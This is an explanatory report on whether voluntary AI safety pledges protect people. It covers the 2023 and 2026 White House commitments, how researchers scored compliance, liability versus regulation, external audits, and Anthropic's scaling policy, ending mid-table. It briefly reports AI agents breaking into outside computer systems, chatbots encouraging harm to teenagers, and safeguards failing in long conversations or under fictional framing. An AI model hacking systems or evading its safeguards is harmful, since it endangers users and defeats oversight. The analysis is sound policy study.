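# Whether voluntary AI safety guidelines protect people, and what stronger protection would take

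## Voluntary guidelines and the three stronger alternatives

Voluntary guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) safety are published rules or promises that carry no legal penalty of their own for breaking them. AI companies write them, alone or together, and so do governments and professional bodies. They cover systems ranging from chatbots that talk with suicidal teenagers to models that could help an amateur build a weapon. Supporters regard them as the quickest way to get precautions into use and as a trial run for later law. Critics suspect that companies keep such promises only when doing so requires little sacrifice. The dispute is partly about whether a given guideline prevented any harm and partly about the alternatives, since a weak guideline may still be better than a badly drafted law.

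### Four kinds of guideline

A pledge is a voluntary guideline that several companies sign together, usually at a government's request. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The accord fits on one page, and President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The Biden administration had obtained an earlier set of commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined a year later (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

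A risk framework is a company's own written policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an early example. Around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, many other companies published or updated theirs. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster Wildeford lists Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42.

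Some companies also publish rules for how a model should behave towards its users. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how the company wants its models to answer, including what they should refuse. Governments and professional bodies issue guidance too. The US standards agency, NIST, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as advice on finding and managing the risks of AI systems. NIST does not penalise organisations that ignore this advice.

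A company can rewrite its own risk framework or behaviour rules whenever it likes, but leaving a pledge is more awkward because the government that asked it to sign is watching.

### Six conditions for protection

A guideline protects people only if it meets six conditions. One example of a guideline is a promise that a chatbot will direct suicidal users to a crisis line.

1. It covers the harm. A promise about suicide does nothing for a user whose eating disorder the chatbot encourages.
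2. It is specific. An outsider can check "we show a crisis number whenever a user mentions suicide", and cannot check "we take wellbeing seriously".
3. It binds those who cause the harm. If a rival company never made the promise, the rival's users get nothing from it. (For a voluntary guideline, "binds" can only mean that the company has publicly accepted the rule.)
4. It is built into the product. Engineers have to turn the sentence into a safeguard, meaning a feature meant to prevent harm, such as a refusal, a filter, a crisis referral or an alert to parents.
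5. It works in real use. A referral that appears when a tester types one alarming message may fail to appear in the fourth hour of a conversation, or when the user says the question is for a novel.
6. It is costly to break. A company that drops or ignores the promise loses something it values, such as money, customers or permission to sell.

Anyone can judge coverage, specificity and reach by reading the document and the list of signatories. Finding out whether a safeguard exists and works takes testing, often with access that only the company can give. Most of these conditions come in degrees, but a complete failure on one undoes the others. For example, if a company can switch off a precise, well-engineered safeguard next quarter without penalty, people can rely on it only until then. Voluntary guidelines start at a disadvantage because they carry no legal penalty of their own, so any consequences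 for breaking them have to come from somewhere else.

### Regulation, design limits and liability

Under regulation, a legislature or agency sets requirements in advance, checks whether companies meet them and punishes those that do not. The strongest form is licensing, which requires a company to get permission before it develops or releases a product.

A design limit, such as a ban on open-ended chat for minors or a cap on session length, restricts what a product can do or for whom. A company can adopt such a limit voluntarily, but the limit is then only as durable as any other voluntary measure. It becomes a stronger alternative when a law requires it. Design limits appeal because protection no longer depends on the model responding well in every one of millions of conversations.

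Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) defines its two main forms by what the victim has to show. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

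Negligence law already applies to AI companies, without any new statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American law places on everyone a general duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to other people or their property. Courts have not yet settled how this duty applies to general-purpose models, especially whether a developer must pay when a criminal misuses its model. States may well answer differently, as they have for gun manufacturers.

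Strict liability for AI is more speculative. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* urges courts to treat the most advanced systems as they treat wild animals or dynamite. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable, but note that courts are slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and usually don't apply the doctrine to products the maker has already sold.

A third route is liability under product law for design defects, which are flaws in how a product was designed rather than in how it was made or what warnings came with it. In 1998, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide judges, moved to a test that weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* points out that this is closer to negligence. Since then, it has been misleading to call liability for design defects strict, as people often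 do. In 2024, it was also unclear whether software counts as a product. In the few decisions that existed, the most common answer was no, except for software inside a physical object.

### The sum a company faces

The following figures are illustrative and describe no real company. A precaution costs a company $10 million and prevents $30 million of harm to other people, so society is $20 million better off if the company takes it. The company, however, counts only the losses that reach its own accounts. Call the share of the harm that it bears *s*, whether through lost customers, bad press or lawsuits. The precaution saves the company 30*s* million dollars, and a company that cares only about profit will take it only when

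30*s* > 10, or *s* > 1/3.

At *s* = 0.1, the company would spend $10 million to save $3 million, so it skips a precaution worth three times its price.

A voluntary guideline closes the gap if breaking a public promise would cost the company another $7 million in lost trust. Sometimes there is no gap to close. At the same *s*, a company would take a $2 million precaution without promising anybody anything. This suggests that voluntary guidelines will look best where precautions are cheap, or where the harm falls on paying customers who can leave, and that a good record there says little about expensive precautions that protect strangers. (Executives care about things other than profit, which helps, though it helps unevenly from one company to the next.)

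Regulation adds a fine for skipping the precaution, whether or not anyone has been hurt. If the regulator catches one offender in five, the fine *F* has to satisfy 0.2*F* > 7, so it must exceed $35 million, which is more than the harm itself. If the regulator catches two in five, the fine only has to exceed $17.5 million. A statute that caps the fine at $1 million would not change the company's decision.

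Liability raises *s* directly. Suppose victims sue and win with probability *q*, and the court then makes the company pay the full $30 million. Including the $3 million it loses anyway, the company expects to lose 3 + 30*q* million dollars by skipping the precaution. This exceeds the precaution's $10 million cost once *q* is above roughly 0.23. If victims sue and win only one time in ten, the expected loss is $6 million, which is $4 million less than the precaution costs.

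Under a mandated design limit, the company can no longer sell the product without the precaution, so it must choose between selling the safer version and selling nothing. It will sell as long as the product earns more than the $10 million the precaution costs. The law still needs a penalty behind it, but an inspector with a test account can often see directly whether a forbidden feature is there. If that raises the chance of detection to 0.9, a fine of $8 million is enough. The drawback is that a design limit is blunt and may also block useful service. If users lose $25 million worth of it, the limit's total cost is $35 million, which is more than the harm it prevents.

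The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects whether a company launches a product. Suppose that $5 million of harm remains after the company takes the precaution, and that the product earns $12 million before the cost of the precaution. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it makes $2 million and launches. Under strict liability, it would owe the $5 million and stay out of the market. Shavell shows that, in general, both rules produce the right amount of care when courts are well informed and injurers are solvent, but negligence allows too much of the risky activity. If the product brings large benefits to people who do not pay for them, however, strict liability can deter too much activity, which is why van der Merwe and colleagues worry that it could suppress useful AI.

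### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

The standard economic treatment of the choice between liability and regulation is by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. His 1983 working paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which became a journal article in 1984, identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer can escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

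Differences in knowledge usually favour liability, because a company tends to know its own product better than an agency does, and liability leaves the choice of precaution to the company. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), analyses a regulator who knows only the average risk and has to set one standard for everybody. Low-risk firms then spend too much on care and high-risk firms too little. AI companies probably know much more about their products than regulators do. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) adds that liability can operate while people still disagree about how dangerous a technology is, whereas an agency that approves products must first decide which risks are acceptable. But as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, if liability is the only restraint, the companies that release the most will be those that judge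 their models safest, however mistaken they are. They compare this problem to the winner's curse at auctions.

Ability to pay and the chance of suit both favour regulation when they are low. Shavell's model puts them into one expression. An injurer who may cause harm *h*, who owns assets *y*, and whom victims sue with probability *q*, does not weigh *h* when deciding how careful to be. It weighs

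*q* × min(*h*, *y*),

the chance of suit times the harm or its assets, whichever is smaller. Divide this by *h* and the result is the share *s* that liability places on the company. With a one-in-two chance of suit, *s* is 0.5 if the company can pay in full, comfortably above the one-third it needed in the sum above, and about 0.17 if it can pay only a third of the bill.

The weakest point of liability for AI may be that victims are unlikely to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that if a criminal uses a chatbot to help steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI played any part. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, similarly argued in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) that people whom an automated system has wrongly refused a job or a loan often lack the evidence to bring a case, or do not realise they have one. The agency left open how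 developers, auditors and the businesses that deploy AI models should share responsibility.

Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation when harm is rare, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while inspectors have to be paid every year. Regulation tends to cost less when millions of people are each harmed slightly, because measuring each victim's damages would cost more than enforcing a rule.

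Shavell concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally best. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would if regulation were used alone, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier firms above it. There are two exceptions. Liability is enough by itself if victims always sue and injurers can always pay, and it adds nothing to regulation if suits are very unlikely or injurers very poor. A later paper, *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, adds a reason for setting standards in advance. Courts make errors, and unpredictable verdicts deter useful businesses, but a clear standard can reduce that risk.

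The four considerations lead to different conclusions for different AI harms. A family with a record of a chatbot's conversations with their child has an identifiable defendant and evidence to show a court, but nobody has an obvious claim for damages when AI-written falsehoods distort an election. Van der Merwe and colleagues favour using both tools, but say that if they had to choose one for the most advanced systems, it would probably be regulation.

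### The case for voluntary guidelines

A company can adopt a voluntary precaution this month and revise it next month without waiting for a legislature. This speed matters most when nobody yet knows which precautions work, and Wildeford warns about passing laws before that is known. For example, American environmental reviews under a well-meant 1970 statute sometimes take more than four or five years, and they have delayed clean-energy projects that would have helped the environment. When several companies have already tried a practice, lawmakers have some evidence that requiring it would be workable.

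Airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their industry associations, and these later became the basis for federal rules. Wildeford expects AI to follow the same path: individual companies write internal policies, governments gather them into joint pledges, the workable parts become common practice, and legislators require it if too many companies ignore it.

Existing laws can also apply to AI where guidelines are voluntary. Regulators fined a political consultant $6 million under a 1991 law on robocalls after he used an AI copy of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. They also fined the company that carried the calls $1 million.

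The most interesting argument is that a voluntary promise can become a legal standard without any legislature acting. Suppose several companies promise to test their models for some danger before release. Experts come to agree that the test is sensible, and most of the industry adopts it. Another company, which may never have made the promise, skips the test, its model hurts someone, and the victim sues for negligence. To decide what reasonable care required, the court looks at what comparable companies do. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence.

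This route is available but has weaknesses. The promise must be specific enough for a court to compare it with what the company did. The industry also sets its own customs, and van der Merwe and colleagues caution that many of the leading technical experts a court might consult have close ties to the companies. A firm that documents a danger creates evidence for a future plaintiff, so fear of lawsuits can discourage it from looking for dangers. The same fear presumably makes company lawyers prefer vague promises to precise ones.

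### The case against

The most obvious objection to voluntary guidelines is that a company can abandon them. In 2018, after employee protests, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation. Wildeford grants that the change may have been justified, but people who had relied on the promise had no remedy, and companies that withdraw such commitments face few immediate consequences.

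Vague wording lets a company fall short of a commitment without visibly breaking it. A phrase such as "appropriate testing" commits the signatory to no particular test, date or result, so a critic who alleges a breach has no specific term to cite. The 2026 accord is one page long, which leaves little room for such details. Researchers have since tried to score how far the signatories of the 2023 pledges did what they promised.

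A promise can also do harm by reassuring people, because parents, journalists and legislators press less hard for a solution if they believe a problem is being dealt with. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. It is hard to establish whether reassurance has delayed any particular law, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the pledge.

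A company that follows voluntary guidelines can lose business to rivals that don't. Suppose the company with the $10 million precaution would also lose $8 million in sales to competitors who release sooner if it acted alone. The precaution would then cost it $18 million, and the company would have to bear 60% of the harm, instead of a third, for the precaution to pay for itself. Every company might prefer that all of them take the precaution, yet each still has a reason to skip it. Regulation that covers the whole market removes the $8 million loss, while a pledge can do so only if every serious competitor signs and keeps to it.

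The aviation comparison may not hold for AI because the timing is different. Airlines had decades to turn habits into rules, and they learned from accidents that were terrible but local. Similarly, the 1911 collapse of a dam at Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Wildeford doubts that rules for AI can develop the same way, because AI capabilities change within two or three years and a large enough failure could leave no chance to legislate afterwards. Wildeford therefore supports voluntary commitments as a first step but expects governments will have to replace them with binding rules sooner than they did in other industries.

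## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

In 2023, leading AI developers made their first major safety commitments to a government, the White House, and researchers have since checked those commitments company by company. Six companies signed a second White House pledge in September 2026, which fixes some of the faults in the 2023 commitments but not others.

### The eight commitments of 2023

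Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House pledge in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The three-page document contained eight commitments. Researchers later divided each commitment into yes-or-no questions, and the right-hand column below shows how many.

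| Commitment | What the companies promised | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | To attack their own models, and have outsiders attack them, in search of dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking | 3 |
| 2. Information sharing | To tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | 4 |
| 3. Security of model weights | To guard unreleased weights against theft, including theft by insiders | 3 |
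| 4. Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 |
| 5. Provenance | To help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 |
| 6. Public reporting | To publish what models can and cannot do, what they are suitable for, and how they did in safety tests | 7 |
| 7. Societal risks | To put research on bias, privacy and similar harms first, and to protect children | 4 |
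| 8. Great challenges | To support AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and to educate workers and citizens | 3 |

A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it has learned. Someone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards, which is why many AI policies include weight security.

The July signatories' promises covered future models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else then on the market. Read literally, the pledge excluded the products people were using that summer, and a company that never surpassed GPT-4 had promised nothing. The September version partly closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

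The Biden administration presented the commitments as an interim step toward law. The July document also announced an executive order and plans to seek bipartisan legislation, according to the summary in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies said they would keep their promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The government later rescinded the executive order, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

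### How researchers scored 16 companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the signatories had kept their promises. Much of the White House text is too vague to judge as kept or broken, so the researchers split it into 30 phrases, kept the original wording, and wrote criteria that turned each phrase into a yes-or-no question, or indicator. With 16 companies, this meant 480 judgments.

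For each judgment, the research team searched the company's own publications up to December 31, 2024, including blog posts, research papers, product policies and safety frameworks. They left out press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two researchers separately scored every indicator from these documents. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, which suggests that a company would have little trouble defending its own reading of them.

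Commitment seven was the vaguest. The companies "commit generally" to giving power to their trust and safety teams, furthering research on AI safety, improving privacy, and keeping children safe. The researchers made one indicator from each, but still had to decide what would count as meeting it. For the teams, they asked whether the company names such a team and whether its documents indicate that the team has adequate resources or real authority. OpenAI failed this indicator, although it had the highest overall score. Only Google and Inflection passed, because they had made trust and safety checks part of the process before launch and had authorised their teams to block malicious users.

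The standard for protecting children was lenient. Meta earned the point by partnering with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which work against child sexual abuse, although end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of such abuse. Blocking abuse images and supervising how a young child uses a chatbot could both count as protecting children, and the commitment did not specify which of them a company had to do.

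The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, with 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

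The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The July group had slightly longer to publish documents, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues therefore think the July companies more likely scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies had partly pledged to do what they were already doing.

Results on individual indicators also suggest that companies do more when it benefits them. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which is also advertising, but none satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, which brings a company little in return.

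Provenance was the great success, with an average of 92%. Half of the companies, however, made no audio or image models and so had little or nothing to label. If all eight received their four points for this reason, 32 of the 480 judgments were free, and the overall average without them would be about 50%. But the eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%, better than the full group managed on any other commitment. Many of them use Content Credentials, a shared technical standard for recording where a file came from, and six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind it. This is the best evidence in the study for what a pledge can do. The promise concerned a definite technical task, an industry standard was available, and no company had to give up a product to comply. (Whether the labels stop anyone from being deceived is a separate question.)

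Weight security had the lowest score, at 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it. No company earned all three points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to detect insider threats.

### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues measured public evidence of compliance, so the average of 53% does not mean that the companies broke half their promises. A zero means that they found no company document good enough to demonstrate that the company had kept that part of the pledge. Except in commitment six, on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such documents.

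A score of zero is stronger evidence of a broken pledge for some commitments than for others. For weight security it is weak evidence, because companies have good reasons not to describe how they protect their weights, and some of the eleven companies that scored zero mostly do not develop models and had few weights to protect. It is still some evidence, because at least one company publicly satisfied every weight-security indicator, so companies could safely disclose something.

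Zeros for third-party reporting are much stronger evidence of a broken commitment, because a bounty for finding flaws works only if the people who might find them know about it. Eight companies scored zero here, and it is hard to see how they could have kept this commitment in secret.

A score of one does not prove compliance either. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them, as with Meta's encryption. Every company received a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with the government, because they gave the institute direct access to their models for risk assessment. The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%. The average also treats all 30 phrases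 as equal, so a company gets as much credit for telling customers what a model is suitable for as for detecting an insider who is copying the model's weights.

Even a complete record of compliance would not show how much harm the pledge prevented. Red-teaming protects people only if it finds a serious flaw that the company then fixes and would not otherwise have found and fixed. The study did not compare the signatories with similar companies that did not sign, and the researchers say that later pledges should include reports that clarify whether companies changed their conduct. Nobody has shown either that the 2023 commitments prevented a particular injury or that they prevented none.

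The one earlier check was in 2024, when the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for *MIT Technology Review*, asked the first seven signatories how they had met each commitment. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. They consider her findings largely consistent with their own. This is somewhat reassuring about the scoring method, but both checks relied on what companies chose to disclose, so they could share the same errors.

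### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a second name, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the one used by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. (xAI is part of SpaceX, so some lists name SpaceX instead.)

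Each company made four commitments:

- to have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
- to give an internal team the authority to deal with the risks it finds;
- to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work;
- to have an independent committee of the board review the findings and the company's response.

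The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that normally pursues companies for deceiving consumers.

Congress had no binding rules ready. On the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election. The same week, a Republican objection blocked a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would have made safety reviews mandatory. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that two of his other bills passed, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency.

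That is one of the better reasons for supporting the accord. The alternative that autumn was probably no federal action. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by the pace of the technology and that consensus was "elusive". A one-page promise can at least take effect before the next generation of models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as "a start" rather than the only thing the companies would do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, with questions left open.

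Trump gave a different reason, that the models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily. This has some merit, since companies know their own systems best, but it fits poorly with an accord that relies on outside auditors. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, emphasised that developers were "moving together as one". If that were true of every serious competitor, a careful company would no longer lose sales to a careless rival.

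Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach. In remarks quoted by Duball, he argued that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger, because the American people bear the harm from the companies' unsafe decisions. A company that counts only its own losses ignores that harm. The accord changes its decisions only to the extent that customers, investors or the president punish it for breaking its word.

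### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates, but the White House published some on December 3, 2026, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each of the six companies agreed to do.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
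| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

This is clearly more specific. By January 1, a company either has or hasn't met a pledge to "hire an external auditor by December 31", while a general commitment to advancing privacy has no such test. A missed deadline is also easier to report, so it should hurt a company's reputation slightly more than falling short of a vague commitment would.

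The details are weaker. For the board review, the companies promised only to "aim" at a date. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. It is also strange that companies hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would presumably check. And because each company writes its own minimum standards, it could meet all five deadlines with standards that prevent very little.

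### What the accord repairs and what it keeps

Wang and colleagues drew three lessons from 2023: commitments should be precise, suit the companies that make them, and be verifiable by the public. The accord's original page offered little precision. The December dates added more, but only about procedures, and they don't specify how safe a model has to be.

The 2026 signatories suit the task better than those of 2023, when the White House asked companies to guard model weights even though they largely did not develop models. The 2026 list is also much shorter, with only six companies. Five of them had signed in 2023, and xAI is new. The other eleven signatories of 2023 are missing, including Microsoft and Amazon, which both ranked in the top six when researchers scored the earlier pledge. The accord does not protect users of companies that have not signed it.

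Microsoft has asked for more than the accord requires. Its policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that governments test the most advanced models before release and that this testing become "mandatory under the rule of law". It also calls for qualified outside bodies to assess models, with more scrutiny as the risk grows. A large company may find mandatory testing easier to afford than a small rival would, so the proposal may partly serve Microsoft's own interests. Still, it counts against the idea that the whole industry would resist binding rules.

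The accord makes its largest advance on verification, because nobody had the job of checking the 2023 pledges. The outside auditors and the board committee could fill that gap. But none of the five December items commits the companies to publishing the auditor's findings. If the reports stay inside the companies, a researcher trying to score the accord in 2028 will have the same problem as Wang and colleagues.

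The 2023 and 2026 pledges both leave parts of third-party oversight undefined. In July 2023, the reporters O'Brien and Miller observed that some of the commitments called for such oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In November 2026, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, found a similar gap in the new accord, which does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

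The accord also covers fewer harms. As Duball and Desai describe them, its four commitments concern the control of powerful models and include nothing like the 2023 promises on labelling AI-generated images, protecting privacy or protecting children. A narrower promise is easier to check and probably easier to keep, but this one does nothing for a teenager in a harmful relationship with a chatbot. Breaking the accord still carries no penalty. Basu reports that the text mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stronger regulation without committing anyone to introduce it.

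Six weeks later, on November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed a similar pledge in Europe, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that "no actor, be it a State, a company or an international organization," can manage all the risks alone. The news site The Next Web reported that month that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Microsoft is not part of the accord. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Google and Meta are part of the accord. The Paris Call's wording resembles that of the White House text of 2023, since a company can decide for itself when testing is appropriate.

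### What an external audit can establish

In an external audit, an outside body checks whether a company follows its safety rules. Suppose a company bars employees from copying model weights without a second person's approval. An auditor can read the rule, confirm that software enforces it, search a year of access logs for exceptions, and have someone try to copy a file without approval. The auditor then knows whether the safeguard exists and whether it worked during that year.

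Audits are most useful where the 2023 scoring was weakest. Eleven companies scored zero on weight security, and readers of the study cannot tell which of them had poor security and which had good security but did not disclose it. An auditor with access to confidential records could tell, and could publish the verdict without revealing how the defences work.

Auditing how a model behaves is harder. An auditor can test only a sample of conversations and may miss failures. If a safeguard fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate the auditor can't rule out at the usual 95% confidence level, which is roughly 3/*n*. So an auditor who runs 3,000 tests and sees no failure can rule out only failure rates above about one in 1,000. If users hold a million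 such conversations a week, up to about 1,000 could still fail. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a short scripted test may not resemble a distressed person's long conversation.

The verdict can also go out of date. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a finding about January's model may not hold for its replacement in March. Desai describes how the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and an organisation called AIUC have responded by combining an established examination of company controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

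An auditor who checks a company against its own rules also cannot make up for bad rules. If the minimum standard is "we review serious risks before release", a company can pass by holding a ten-minute meeting before every release. When a company chooses the scope of the audit, it can leave out whatever it expects to fail. Desai warns that customers may then mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system.

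Under the accord, the company hires and pays its auditor, and it can presumably hire a different one next year. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, defined criteria, and an independent review of the assessors' work. Desai also argues that a firm that helped design a set of controls deserves scrutiny if it later judges them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, and would gain from qualification rules that keep out cheaper competitors. Another auditor who might gain from such rules argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones.

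Their interest does not make the argument wrong. A company that wants only a clean report has no reason to pay for a demanding audit, and an outsider who sees two favourable reports cannot easily tell which auditor worked harder. Without common standards, the cheaper and more lenient auditor tends to win the business. Desai acknowledges, however, that if stricter rules make audits too expensive for small developers, part of the market will go without them.

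Finally, an auditor can report a danger but cannot stop a release. Under the accord, the findings go to a board committee, and the company decides whether to fix the problem, test further or hold the model back. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that frontier development itself can be limited in ways outsiders can verify and audit. An auditor could then check whether a company had stayed within a limit set by someone else. This would protect people only if an authority could act when the auditor reported a breach.

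### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

One proposal would give companies a strong reason to accept outside standards voluntarily. The government would approve private bodies to write safety standards and certify the developers that meet them, and certified developers would be protected from certain lawsuits. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, set out a version in 2025 that would protect them from claims over customers' misuse of a model. If the government withdrew its approval from a lax body, every company certified by that body would lose the protection.

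The arrangement offers each side something it lacks. Private bodies can hire technical experts and revise a standard faster than a legislature can, and companies get relief from unpredictable verdicts. Losing certification would also hurt a company, unlike breaking the accord's promises.

But companies would shop for the easiest certificate. Take again the precaution that costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of harm, a tenth of which the company would bear even without lawsuits. Suppose that victims sue and win 40% of the time. A company that skips the precaution expects to lose $15 million, made up of $3 million for its own share of the harm and $12 million (40% of $30 million) in lawsuits, so it pays the $10 million. Now suppose that an approved body offers full protection from these lawsuits to any company that carries out a check costing $2 million, which prevents only $5 million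 of the harm. The company would pay $2 million for the check and bear a tenth of the remaining $25 million, for a total of $4.5 million. It therefore chooses the certificate over the precaution, which leaves $25 million of harm that the threat of lawsuits would have prevented.

Supporters reply that the government would refuse to approve such a lenient body. It might, but the reason for using private bodies was that officials lacked expertise, and they would need much of that expertise to tell which bodies are lenient. In other industries, private certification saves an agency work because it supervises a handful of inspectors instead of thousands of firms. It might save little work in AI, because so few companies build the most advanced models.

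Victims would also lose compensation. In Shavell's analysis, lawsuits push the riskiest companies to exceed a common standard. Full immunity would remove that pressure.

A weaker form of protection would avoid some of this. A court could presume that a certified company had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. If the presumption cut victims' chance of winning from 40% to 25%, the company with the lenient certificate would expect to lose another $6.25 million (25% of $25 million), bringing its total to $10.75 million. It would still do better to take the full precaution. If the presumption cut the chance to 20%, the total would be $9.5 million and the company would choose the lenient certificate.

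## Anthropic's promise to hold back dangerous models

The 2026 accord leaves each company to write its own minimum standards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published such standards since September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, the company made an unusual promise to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026, but nine months later it announced that it had delayed training its next model.

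The policy covers only catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) describes as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Harms such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's eating disorder fall outside the policy, and Anthropic deals with them in other rules. Anthropic addresses SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risk, in a separate document.

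### Thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic modeled the policy's structure on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter containment in laboratories that handle more dangerous germs. The policy's levels are called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning an ability that makes the current level of safeguards inadequate, the company has to move up a level. Each level has a security standard, which protects the model's weights from theft, and a deployment standard, which limits the harm people can do by using the model.

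Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version of May that year, set four thresholds.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
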